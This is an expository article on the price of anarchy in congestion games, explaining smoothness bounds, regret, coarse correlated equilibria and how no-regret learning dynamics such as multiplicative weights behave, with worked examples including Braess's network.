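# The price of anarchy when agents learn: smoothness bounds and no-regret dynamics

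## Congestion games, inefficient equilibria and regret

The price of anarchy is a measure, used in game theory and computer science, of how much a shared system loses when the people or programs using it each look after themselves. It is a ratio. On top is the total cost at the worst equilibrium, an equilibrium being an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. Underneath is the lowest total cost that a planner directing everyone could reach. A value of 1 means that self-interest does no damage, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the bill. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999 and Papadimitriou later supplied the name, according to Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*

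Much of the work on the price of anarchy concerns congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads or network links, and each resource's cost rises, or at least does not fall, as more players use it. The game is atomic if it has finitely many players, each with a noticeable effect on the load, and non-atomic if it has a continuum of players, each with a negligible effect. The non-atomic game is a fair model of cars on a busy road network. The social cost is the sum of all players' costs. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice.

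A bound on the price of anarchy covers only players who reach an equilibrium. A commuter who keeps switching routes may never reach one, and neither may a program that adjusts its choices after every round. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden (2015) examined whether the bound still holds while players learn. His answer requires players to have low regret, which is a much weaker condition than equilibrium.

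### Braess's network

The best-known example of an inefficient equilibrium comes from the mathematician Dietrich Braess. One unit of traffic, made up of a continuum of drivers, travels from s to t by two routes. The upper route runs through a junction v. Its first road has cost x, where x is the fraction of all traffic using that road, and its second road has a fixed cost of 1. The lower route runs through a junction w and has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Traffic splits evenly, each driver's cost is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, and nobody gains by switching.

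Now suppose someone builds a zero-cost link from v to w. A driver who uses it takes both load-dependent roads and neither fixed-cost road. While traffic is still evenly split, that trip costs 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so drivers start switching to it. The load-dependent roads fill up as they do, but neither can cost more than 1, the cost of the fixed road it replaces, so no driver has a reason to switch back. At equilibrium, everyone takes the link and each trip costs 1 + 1 = 2. Either old route would also cost 2.

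A planner would leave the link empty. Let p and q be the fractions of traffic on the two load-dependent roads, so that the fixed roads carry 1 − p and 1 − q. The social cost is then

p² + (1 − p) + q² + (1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q = 1/2, where it equals 1.5. The price of anarchy is therefore 2/1.5 = 4/3, and the new road has made every single driver worse off. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, put a finite population of learning algorithms on this same network, again with a cost of 1.5 at the optimum and 2 at the equilibrium.

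Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any non-atomic network, whatever its size or layout, if the roads have affine costs, meaning costs of the form ax + b with a and b at least zero. Two parallel roads are enough to reach this bound. Roughgarden (2016), in his Kalai Prize lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, traces the example to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One road has cost x, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and the other always has cost 1. At equilibrium, all drivers take the first road and each incurs a cost of 1, whereas an even split would give an average cost of 3/4.

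Without the restriction to affine costs, the ratio can grow without limit. If the cost of the first of Pigou's roads is x raised to some power instead of x, all drivers still take that road and each has a cost of 1. But as the power rises, a planner could bring the cost for most drivers close to zero by diverting a small fraction of them to the other road.

### Why players may miss an equilibrium

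In non-atomic routing with continuous cost functions, an equilibrium always exists, and all the equilibria of a given network have the same social cost. Other games lack these guarantees, and Roughgarden gives several reasons why their players might never reach an equilibrium.

A game may have several equilibria. If two drivers each want the road the other is not on, there are two equilibria, and the drivers have no way of agreeing on one unless they talk. A game may also have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player makes a definite choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ordinary congestion games always have at least one pure equilibrium, but there may be none if players differ in weight, for example because a lorry adds more to the load than a car does.

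The remaining obstacle is that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable amount of time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that players therefore cannot reliably find one either, because any procedure they follow, alone or together, is itself an algorithm. This is a worst-case result, and an equilibrium may well be easy to find for a particular road network. But a guarantee for games in general cannot simply assume that the players will reach equilibrium.

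### Regret

Regret compares what a player paid with what the same player would have paid by sticking to one choice throughout. Write sᵗ for the choices that everyone made in round t and Cᵢ(sᵗ) for player i's cost in that round. Write Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) for the cost that player i would have paid by choosing a while all the others did exactly what they did. After T rounds, player i's average regret is

Rᵢ(T) = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − minₐ (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ).

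Regret here is short for external regret, which Blum and Mansour introduce in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* with the example of a daily drive to work. In a numerical version, five drivers each choose between roads A and B every morning, and each driver's cost is the number of drivers on the chosen road. One driver starts with A and then always takes the road that had the lower cost the day before. The other four happen to split with three on A and one on B on the first day, one on A and three on B on the second, and continue to alternate.

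| Round | Others on A | Others on B | Cost of A | Cost of B | Road taken | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | A | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | A | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | A | 4 |
| Total | | | 16 | 14 | | 20 |

Road B every day would have cost 14, so the driver's average regret is (20 − 14)/5 = 1.2. If the pattern continued, the driver's cost would stay at 4 a day while either road, used every day, would average about 3, so average regret would stay near 1 however many rounds were played. Tossing a coin each morning would have lowered the expected cost to 3 a day, leaving an expected average regret of only 0.2 after five rounds and zero after six.

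Any way of playing under which average regret falls towards zero as rounds accumulate counts as no-regret learning. Hartline proves that no deterministic rule can guarantee this, because an adversary who knows the rule can always put the high cost on the option it is about to select. Randomised rules can, and some of them are very simple. One is multiplicative weights, which shifts probability away from choices that have recently been expensive. For one version of it, Blum and Mansour show that expected average regret is at most 2√(ln N / T) after T rounds with N choices, if costs lie between 0 and 1. With two roads, the bound is about 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 1,000, whatever the other drivers do. Drivers who learn only the cost of the road they took can also bring their average regret towards zero, but more slowly.

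Low regret is a modest standard because it compares the driver only with the best single road. A driver who had guessed right every morning would have had a cost of only 10 in the table above, and Blum and Mansour prove that no rule can guarantee coming close to such a driver's cost against every possible sequence of costs. The formula also holds the other drivers' choices fixed, although they might have reacted if our driver had settled on road B. A player who picks the best response to the others in every round also has no regret, so low regret is a weaker assumption than the rationality economists usually assume.

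### From Nash to coarse correlated equilibrium

Players with low regret reach a looser kind of equilibrium than Nash, and they may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden uses a small game to show how much looser it is. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on its resource.

In a pure Nash equilibrium of this game, the four players use four different resources and each has a cost of 1, the lowest possible. There are 360 such equilibria, counting which player uses which resource, and nothing in the game favors one over the others.

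In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player randomises independently, and no player can lower its expected cost by changing its own probabilities. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. Here each player could roll a fair die to pick a resource. Each of the other three players picks the same resource with probability 1/6, so a player's expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2 whichever resource it uses, and it can't lower that cost by changing its probabilities.

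A correlated equilibrium does not require players to randomize independently. A mediator draws a joint outcome from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, given its recommendation, expects to gain by deviating. For example, suppose the mediator picks uniformly among all outcomes in which one resource has two players and two other resources have one each. A player who follows the recommendation is equally likely to be sharing or alone, so its expected cost is 3/2. If it moves to another resource instead, it will find half a player there on average, so its expected cost is still 3/2.

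In a coarse correlated equilibrium the players must decide before they hear anything. Each can agree to follow the mediator or commit in advance to one fixed choice a, and following must be at least as good:

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every choice a.

Suppose the mediator now keeps only the outcomes in which the occupied resources are 0, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 5. Following the advice still costs 3/2 on average, and so does committing to any one resource, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player sent to resource 0 can infer that the odd-numbered resources are all empty and could move to resource 1, where the cost would be only 1.

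Each of these sets contains the one before, so its worst equilibrium is at least as inefficient. A pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which every probability is 0 or 1, and a mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's action independently. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who cannot gain by deviating after hearing the mediator's advice cannot gain by committing to a deviation before hearing it.

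### What low regret implies about the record of play

The connection with learning follows almost directly from the definitions. Drawing one round at random from a record of T rounds of play gives a probability distribution over joint outcomes. Player i's expected cost under that distribution is its average cost over the T rounds, and its expected cost of committing to an action a is the average cost it would have incurred by playing a in every round. Player i's regret is the largest amount, over all actions a, by which the first average exceeds the second. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret, an equivalence that Hartline states as a theorem. When regret is small but positive, the distribution is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, proves that the error is no larger than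 the players' average regret. The players can all use different learning rules and need not know one another's costs, but they must all have low regret.

All of this concerns averages, and the players' behaviour may never settle from one round to the next. In the six-resource game, the last of the mediator's distributions covers 72 outcomes, and the players could cycle through them in order. Every player would have zero regret at the end of each full cycle, even though in every round two players share a resource while three resources are empty. A player who looked back at its own choices could notice that moving one resource along each time would have reduced its cost to 1. External regret does not capture this improvement because it compares a player's choices only with fixed ones. A stricter measure, swap regret, does capture it by considering whether a player should have replaced every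 use of one choice with another. Blum and Mansour explain that play with vanishing swap regret leads to correlated equilibria.

Every pure equilibrium of the six-resource game is optimal, so its price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1. Yet players with no regret can incur one and a half times the optimal cost indefinitely. The example doesn't establish whether any sensible learning rule would lead them into such a cycle, but it does show that a guarantee for a game's pure equilibria need not hold for its learners. A guarantee for learners must rest on a property of the game that also holds away from equilibrium. Roughgarden's smoothness inequality is one such property, and it gives a bound of 5/2 for atomic congestion games with affine costs.

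## The proof that covers all low-regret play

In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) bounded the social cost of play, assuming only that players have low regret. They called the resulting ratio the price of total anarchy and proved that it matches the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria in several broad classes of games.

They obtained these results by reworking existing proofs, one class of games at a time. Roughgarden explained why so many of the proofs could be reworked, first in a 2009 conference paper and then in the 2015 journal version. Most of them had the same form, and any bound proved that way automatically holds for players with low regret.

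### The smoothness inequality

Take two outcomes of a game, s and s*. Think of s as what the players are doing and s* as what a planner would have them do. Let one player at a time switch from its part of s to its part of s* while everyone else stays put, and add up what the switchers would pay. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s),

where C is the social cost. The left-hand side is not the cost of any one outcome, because a different player is switching in each term. If λ and μ are small, a player who moves to its part of the plan does not suffer much from the others' failure to do the same.

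Now suppose that s is a Nash equilibrium and s* is the cheapest outcome. The proof takes three lines:

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s)

≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The first line uses the definition of social cost, and the third uses smoothness. If μ is less than 1, moving μ·C(s) to the left and dividing by 1−μ gives C(s) ≤ [λ/(1−μ)]·C(s*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1−μ). Roughgarden calls the best bound of this form the robust price of anarchy.

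Only the second line uses the fact that s is an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, a player cannot gain from any change, but the proof needs only that player i cannot gain by switching to s*ᵢ, a fixed choice that does not depend on what the others are doing. Regret compares a player's costs with the costs of fixed choices like this one.

### From one outcome to a record of play

Since s*ᵢ is one of the fixed choices that regret takes into account, player i's average cost over T rounds is at most Rᵢ(T) more than it would have paid by playing s*ᵢ throughout. Adding this up over all players, and applying the smoothness inequality in every round, gives

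(1/T) Σₜ C(sᵗ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·(1/T) Σₜ C(sᵗ) + Σᵢ Rᵢ(T).

Rearranging as before,

(1/T) Σₜ C(sᵗ) ≤ [λ/(1−μ)]·C(s*) + [Σᵢ Rᵢ(T)]/(1−μ).

As the regrets fall towards zero, the last term disappears and the learners' average cost satisfies the same bound as the cost of a Nash equilibrium. This is Roughgarden's extension theorem. The players need not know s* or use any particular learning rule. But the smoothness inequality must hold for every outcome s, because the learners might play anything in a given round.

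The bound applies to the average over rounds, so individual rounds can be much worse. It also depends only on the sum of the regrets, so a player who beats every fixed choice can make up for one who does not. Nadav and Roughgarden later proved that no weaker condition on the players is enough to guarantee the bound.

Other sensible-looking ways of adapting can do much worse than low-regret play. Roughgarden cites an example by Mirrokni and Vetta in which k players take turns switching to whatever is best for them at that moment. The players want to maximise a benefit instead of minimising a cost. Smoothness guarantees low-regret players at least half of the greatest possible total benefit, but the players who take turns never achieve more than 1/k of it.

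### Where 5/2 comes from

In an atomic congestion game with affine costs, resource e costs each of its users aₑx + bₑ when x players use it, with aₑ and bₑ at least zero. Let xₑ be the number of users in outcome s and x*ₑ the number in s*. A player who switches to its part of s* finds at most xₑ + 1 users on each resource there, counting itself. Exactly x*ₑ players have resource e in their part of s*, so the switchers pay at most

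Σₑ [aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ]·x*ₑ

in total. To turn this into a smoothness bound, Roughgarden uses an inequality from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, which holds for all non-negative whole numbers y and z:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Setting y = x*ₑ and z = xₑ bounds the aₑ terms. For the bₑ terms, since bₑ is nonnegative, bₑx*ₑ is at most (5/3)bₑx*ₑ + (1/3)bₑxₑ. The sum is therefore at most (5/3)·C(s*) + (1/3)·C(s), so the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth and the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

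The two fractions come from two tight cases. With y = 1 and z = 1, the inequality requires λ + μ to be at least 2, and with y = 1 and z = 2 it requires λ + 4μ to be at least 3. Both hold with equality at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The inequality depends on loads being whole numbers, because at y = 1 and z = 1.5 the left-hand side would be 2.5 and the right-hand side only about 2.42.

In the non-atomic game, one more driver adds a negligible amount to the load, so the "+1" drops out. The required inequality becomes yz ≤ y² + z²/4, which holds because y² − yz + z²/4 = (y − z/2)² ≥ 0. This gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and so the familiar bound of 4/3. The extension theorem adds nothing here, because all coarse correlated equilibria of a non-atomic congestion game have the same social cost.

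The same method works for auctions, with benefits in place of costs. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games: Robustness of Fast Convergence*, list this auction's smoothness parameters as (1 − 1/e, 1), so low-regret bidders achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible total benefit in the long run. The ratio of the greatest possible benefit to the benefit achieved is therefore at most about 1.58.

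Players who never get their regret down to zero still fall under a weaker bound. Suppose each player's average cost is at most 1 + ε times that of its best fixed choice. The factor 1 + ε then carries through the second and third lines of the proof, and the bound becomes

(1 + ε)λ / [1 − μ(1 + ε)].

For affine congestion games, the guarantee loosens from 2.5 to 1.833/0.633, or about 2.89, if each player's cost is within 10% of that of their best fixed choice (ε = 0.1). It weakens quickly as ε grows, and with these values of λ and μ it disappears at ε = 2, when each player's cost is three times that of their best fixed choice. Christodoulou and colleagues found other parameters that give a finite bound for every ε.

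A planner might prefer to know how much extra capacity would make up for the lack of coordination. Roughgarden shows that when players in an affine congestion game have low regret, their long-run average social cost is no higher than the lowest a planner could achieve in the same game with two copies of every player.

### Tight classes and games outside them

In congestion games, a proof that covers all low-regret play can still give the best possible bound for pure Nash equilibria. Roughgarden proves that, for any set of permitted cost functions, the best smoothness bound for the class of all congestion games that use them equals the price of anarchy of the worst pure Nash equilibria in that class. He calls such a class tight. In a tight class, the worst case for low-regret play is no worse than the worst case for pure equilibria.

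For affine costs, a game with three players and six resources shows that 5/2 cannot be improved. The resources are u₀, u₁, u₂, v₀, v₁ and v₂, and a resource with x users costs each of them x/2. Player i can take the pair uᵢ, vᵢ or the triple uᵢ₊₁, vᵢ₊₁, vᵢ₊₂, where the numbering wraps round after 2. If all three players take their pairs, no resource is shared and each player's cost is 1. If all three take their triples, every u has one user and every v has two, so each player's cost is 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 5/2. A player who switched back to its pair would be the second user of uᵢ and the third user of vᵢ, and its cost would still be 1 + 3/2 = 5/2. The triples are therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio is 5/2. The loads are the two tight cases of the inequality, with one planned user and one actual user on each u, and one planned user and two actual users on each v. Roughgarden's general proof builds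 its worst-case games from tight cases in the same way.

Tightness compares the worst game for equilibria with the worst game for learners, so it doesn't establish how equilibria and learners compare in a particular game. In the six-resource game of the previous section, for instance, low-regret play can have a higher cost than any pure equilibrium.

That game is also a network of parallel links, where each player picks one of several roads between the same two places. If the roads have affine costs, a pure equilibrium costs at worst 4/3 of the optimum. No smoothness proof can establish this bound, because the bound would then apply to mixed equilibria too, and four players who each choose uniformly at random among six roads already incur 3/2 of the optimum. The known proofs of 4/3 rely on further properties of pure equilibria, such as that they minimise a certain function of the loads. Tightness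 fails here because the class restricts the shape of the network as well as the cost functions. The general guarantee of 5/2 still holds for learners on parallel links, but the 4/3 bound does not.

In network formation games, smoothness gives no bound. Players are the points of a network, they pay for the links they build, and each has an infinite cost if the network is not connected. Suppose there are two players, and the first builds the link between them in s while the second builds it in s*. Both outcomes have finite cost. But if the first player switches to its part of s*, which is to build nothing, while the second still plays s, there is no link and the cost is infinite. No finite λ and μ can therefore satisfy the inequality. Bounds for pure equilibria of these games exist, but their proofs consider deviations that depend on what the other players have built. In most models of this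 type, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is strictly worse than the worst pure one, so a different proof would not extend the pure bounds to coarse correlated equilibria either.

### How quickly the guarantee takes hold

The regret term can be large in early rounds. For affine congestion games it equals one and a half times the sum of the regrets. With two roads, and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the version of multiplicative weights described earlier has an expected average regret of at most about 0.05 after 1,000 rounds. The extra cost is then at most about 0.08 per player per round. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

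Foster and colleagues show that it falls much faster if one accepts a slightly larger ratio. They require a learner's total cost, multiplied by 1 − ε, to be at most the total cost of any fixed choice plus a term A/ε. Hedge, a standard form of multiplicative weights, satisfies this with A equal to the logarithm of the number of choices d, if its learning rate is ε. Putting the condition through the smoothness proof gives an average social cost of at most

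[λ/(1−μ−ε)]·C(s*) + (n/T)·A/[ε(1−μ−ε)]

for n players. The last term now shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With two roads and ε = 0.05, the ratio for affine games rises from 2.5 to about 2.70, and the extra cost per player is at most about 0.02 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 after 10,000. The standard bound at 10,000 rounds is 0.025.

Syrgkanis and colleagues had already reached a rate of 1/T without worsening the ratio. But their players had to be told the average cost of each choice over everything the others might have done, which a real driver has no way of knowing. Foster and colleagues' players need only the costs that actually arose. A similar result holds for players who see only the cost of their own choice, although A then grows roughly in proportion to the number of choices.

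### Players who come and go

The proof so far assumes that the same players meet in every round. Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos instead let each player leave with some probability after each round, to be replaced by a newcomer with different costs and choices. The optimum s* then keeps changing, and a single departure might change the strategy it assigns to every player. No learner can keep up with a benchmark that changes all the time.

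Their solution is to compare the learners with a plan that is slightly worse than the optimum but changes less often. Foster and colleagues extend this result to more learning rules and faster turnover. If the plan's cost is always at most ρ times the current optimum, the ratio in their bound is multiplied by ρ, and n in the last term becomes n plus the expected number of times any player's part of the plan changes. One suitable rule is Hedge with a little random choice mixed in, which stops the probability of any option from falling so low that the learner takes too long to return to it.

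This bound is still useful only when turnover is modest. With ε = 0.05 and a million rounds, the extra cost is at most about 0.01 per player per round if each player's part of the plan changes once every 100,000 rounds on average. If it changes once every 1,000 rounds, the limit rises to about 0.94, which is almost useless when no cost can exceed 1. These are upper limits, and real learners may cope with far more change.

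### Queues that carry work over

Queues violate a more basic assumption, that one round's choices do not alter the next round's game. Suppose two routers each receive packets of data and send one packet per round to one of two servers. Each server can process one packet per round. If two packets arrive together, the server processes the older one and sends the other back to wait.

Suppose each router receives 0.9 packets per round on average. A planner would give each router its own server and keep up. If each router instead picks a server by tossing its own coin, neither has any regret in expectation, because the two servers are equally likely to be busy. But they choose the same server half the time, so the servers process at most 1.5 packets per round on average while 1.8 arrive. The backlog therefore keeps growing, and its ratio to the planner's backlog has no upper bound.

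The smoothness bound cannot account for this because it compares costs within one round and treats each round's optimum as given. In *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), Gaitonde and Tardos prove that the backlog stays under control if the servers have enough spare capacity and every queue has low regret, with high probability, over sufficiently long windows. The argument relies on old packets having priority. If a queue held very old packets throughout a window, they would have won against newer ones at any server, so a queue with low regret must have cleared many of them. The backlog therefore tends to fall whenever it is large. The proof still depends on low regret, but it uses spare capacity in place of the smoothness inequality.

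### Costs with a negative intercept

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) object to the ratio itself, partly because they consider it too permissive. Suppose N drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's cost is the number of drivers on their road. The optimum is an even split, with a social cost of N²/2. If everyone takes the same road, the social cost is N², which is twice the optimum and so within the bound of 5/2. Yet each driver's cost is N, when tossing a coin would have guaranteed an expected cost of at most (N + 1)/2. This is a fair criticism of 5/2 as a standard of good performance, but it is not an example of low-regret play, since any one of these drivers would have had a cost of 1 by always taking the empty road.

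Piliouras and colleagues also object to the requirement that aₑ and bₑ be nonnegative. Consider a machine that takes one second to do a job but needs another second to reset between jobs. The first user takes one second and each further user adds two, so the cost with x users is 2x − 1. This is positive at every load that can occur, but its intercept is −1, so the derivation of 5/2 does not cover it. They add that straight lines fitted to measured delays often have negative intercepts too. They prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded for a class of games that includes all affine costs that are positive and increasing at loads that can occur.

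Two players and four resources are enough. Call the resources AA, AB, BA and BB. The first player's choice A consists of AA and AB, and its choice B consists of BA and BB. The second player's choice A consists of AA and BA, and its choice B consists of AB and BB. Whatever they do, they share exactly one resource and each has one other to itself. A resource with a single user costs a small amount δ, less than 1/2. With two users, AA and BB cost w + 1 − δ, AB costs w − δ and BA costs 1 − δ, where w is any number above 1. Adding the shared resource to the unshared one gives these totals:

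| First player | Second player | Shared resource | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | AA | w + 1 |
| A | B | AB | w |
| B | A | BA | 1 |
| B | B | BB | w + 1 |

The second and third rows are both equilibria, because a player who deviates from either incurs a cost of w + 1. Each player's cost is w in one equilibrium and 1 in the other, so the price of anarchy is w, which can be arbitrarily large. Low regret does not rule out the worse equilibrium, since two players who stay there forever have no regret. With w = 100 and δ = 0.1, resource AB costs 0.1 for one user and 99.9 for two, and the line through these points is 99.8x − 99.7.

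The ratio can be large even without steep costs. In a second example, two players choose between two identical roads, each of which costs a player ε² when used alone and ε when shared. The pure equilibria are optimal, but if both players choose by tossing a fair coin, the expected social cost is (1 + ε)/(2ε) times the optimum. For ε = 0.01 that is 50.5, although neither player ever incurs a cost above 0.01.

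A non-negative intercept matters because it limits how much a second user can raise the cost. If a and b are at least zero, 2a + b is at most twice a + b, so going from one user to two at most doubles the cost. With 2x − 1 the cost triples, and with the line for AB it rises 999-fold.

The objection does not affect the extension theorem, whose proof does not involve intercepts. Roughgarden's result on tight classes also covers any costs that are non-negative and never fall as the load rises. If every resource costs 2x − 1, for instance, his conditions give λ = 13/5 and μ = 2/5, so the bound is 13/3 for both equilibria and low-regret play. An engineer whose fitted costs have negative intercepts can't use the 5/2 bound, but can work out the bound for those costs.

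A harder problem is that the ratio depends on the zero point of the cost scale. Piliouras and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to all of a player's costs changes neither its incentives nor how it learns. If both players in the four-resource game with w = 100 also had a fixed cost of 100, each would bear a cost of 200 in the bad equilibrium and 101 in the good one. The price of anarchy would drop from 100 to just under 2, although the bad equilibrium would still cost each player 99 more than the good one.

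## What particular learning rules do in congestion games

The smoothness bound covers every way of playing with low regret, including the worst. Researchers who study one learning rule in one type of congestion game can often prove more. Some of their results guarantee far better outcomes than the bound does. Others show outcomes worse than the bound, but these are not counterexamples because the players' regret is not low.

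A non-atomic game with two identical roads illustrates both. The total load is 1, each road's cost equals its load, and a share x of the travellers takes the first road. The average cost, x² + (1 − x)², has its minimum of 1/2 at an even split. The even split is also the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1.

### Most days are close to equilibrium

A traveller who always used the first road would pay the average of x, and one who always used the second would pay the average of 1 − x. The smaller of these is at most 1/2. Average regret is therefore at least the average of

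x² + (1 − x)² − 1/2 = 2(x − 1/2)².

If regret is small, the share x on the first road cannot often be far from 1/2. With an average regret of 0.001, x is below 40% or above 60% on at most one day in twenty.

In 2006, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett proved a general result of this kind: in non-atomic routing, travellers with no regret are close to equilibrium on most days. A potential function helps to explain why. For each road, take the area under its cost curve from zero up to its current load fₑ, and add these areas together to get Φ(f). If costs never fall as the load rises, Φ is convex and the equilibrium f* minimises it. A convex function never dips below its tangents, and the slope of Φ with respect to a road's load is that road's cost, so

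Φ(f) − Φ(f*) ≤ Σₑ cₑ(fₑ)·(fₑ − f*ₑ).

The right-hand side is the travellers' cost that day, minus what the cost of the flow f* would have been at that day's road costs. Since f* is a fixed mixture of routes, the average of this difference over many days is at most the travellers' average regret. The left-hand side is never negative, so if its average is close to zero, it is close to zero on most days. This argument therefore limits how often play can be far from equilibrium, whereas the smoothness bound limits only the average cost.

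### Small steps in atomic games

Low regret does not keep atomic players near equilibrium. In the earlier game with four players and six resources, they could cycle forever at 3/2 of the optimal cost without any regret. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos proved in 2009 that in almost all congestion games, multiplicative weights with small steps instead leads to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. Their analysis uses the replicator dynamic, the limit of multiplicative weights as the steps shrink to zero. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) reports that randomised versions with small enough steps also reach pure equilibria with high probability.

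Atomic games also have a potential, which is the sum over all resources of the cost with one user, the cost with two users, and so on up to the current load. When one player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. If the players randomise independently, the expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player changes them. Piliouras and colleagues deduce that at a mixed equilibrium the curvatures in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to zero. Unless the potential is flat in all of them, it must curve downwards in at least one, and learners who drift in that direction keep moving away from the equilibrium.

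In the mixed equilibrium of the six-resource game, all four players choose resources at random. If one player becomes slightly more likely to choose resource 0, the others do better by using it less, which makes it even more attractive to the first player. This process continues until each player uses a different resource, and the social cost falls to the optimum. On parallel links with affine costs, the 4/3 bound also holds again for learners who reach a pure equilibrium, though low regret alone cannot guarantee it.

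Different learning rules can give different results even where smoothness guarantees that every equilibrium is efficient. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2023) studies games in which the smoothness bound approaches full efficiency as the number of players grows. If the bound does so fast enough, a rule called optimistic mirror descent, which treats the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's, brings almost all players close to a best response. Ordinary mirror descent, the family that includes multiplicative weights, can fail to approach a Nash equilibrium even in two-player zero-sum games, where smoothness guarantees full efficiency. The paper also proves that a variant called clairvoyant mirror descent achieves better total welfare than smoothness guarantees, while its average play converges to coarse correlated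 equilibrium.

### The equilibria behind the 5/2 bound

The three-player game that attains 5/2 has a bad equilibrium where everyone takes a triple of resources and an optimal one where everyone takes a pair. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a player's two opponents take their pairs. Piliouras and colleagues' calculation implies that the player's expected cost is q₁ + q₂ higher with the triple than with the pair. The pair is therefore strictly better unless both opponents are certain to take their triples, in which case the two choices have equal cost.

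The potential has its maximum value, 6, when all three players take their triples, and is 3 when they all take their pairs. Learners who always lower the potential therefore cannot approach the bad equilibrium if they start by giving both choices some probability. They end up at the optimum, even though this game is the one used to prove that the 5/2 bound cannot be improved. In another standard example, a four-player network from Awerbuch and colleagues, the bad equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential. Nearby learners slow down as they approach it, then move away to the optimal equilibrium.

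These results concern particular examples and do not establish a bound below 5/2 for learners. Some high-cost equilibria are also stable. In the two-player, four-resource game described earlier, whose costs have negative intercepts, one equilibrium costs w times as much as the other, and both attract learners. For w = 2, Piliouras and colleagues calculate that the replicator dynamic leads to the worse equilibrium from about 26% of starting points, so the average outcome costs 1.26 times the optimum. For larger w, the average is at most 2w/(w + 1) times the optimum, which is less than 2 even when the worse equilibrium costs 100 times as much as the better one. However, subtracting a constant from every cost can again make the ratio arbitrarily large.

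### Overshooting with a fixed learning rate

Small steps matter a great deal. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, examined what happens if the learning rate ε stays fixed while traffic grows. Take the two identical roads again, now with a total load of N. Multiplicative weights multiplies each road's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The costs are Nx and N(1 − x), so the share on the first road in the next round is

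x′ = x / [x + (1 − x)·exp(a(2x − 1))], where a = N·ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For small ε, a is approximately the learning rate times the traffic. The a in Chotibut and colleagues' paper is twice as large. The table shows the percentage of travellers on the first road, starting from 60%.

| a | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 45.2 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
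| 5 | 60 | 35.6 | 70.0 | 24.0 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 16.9 | 99.4 | 0.8 | 99.3 |

Near the even split, a small deviation d becomes about (1 − a/2)d after one round. At a = 2 the deviation vanishes almost at once, and at a = 3 it changes sign and halves. Above a = 4 it changes sign and grows, because all the travellers move away from the crowded road at the same time. Chotibut and colleagues prove that every mixed starting point leads to the even split if a is at most 4, and that nearly every one leads to a two-round cycle if a is larger. At a = 10, the share on the first road ends up alternating between about 0.7% and 99.3%. The average cost per traveller is then 0.986N, which is 1.97 times the optimum, and this ratio approaches 2 as a grows.

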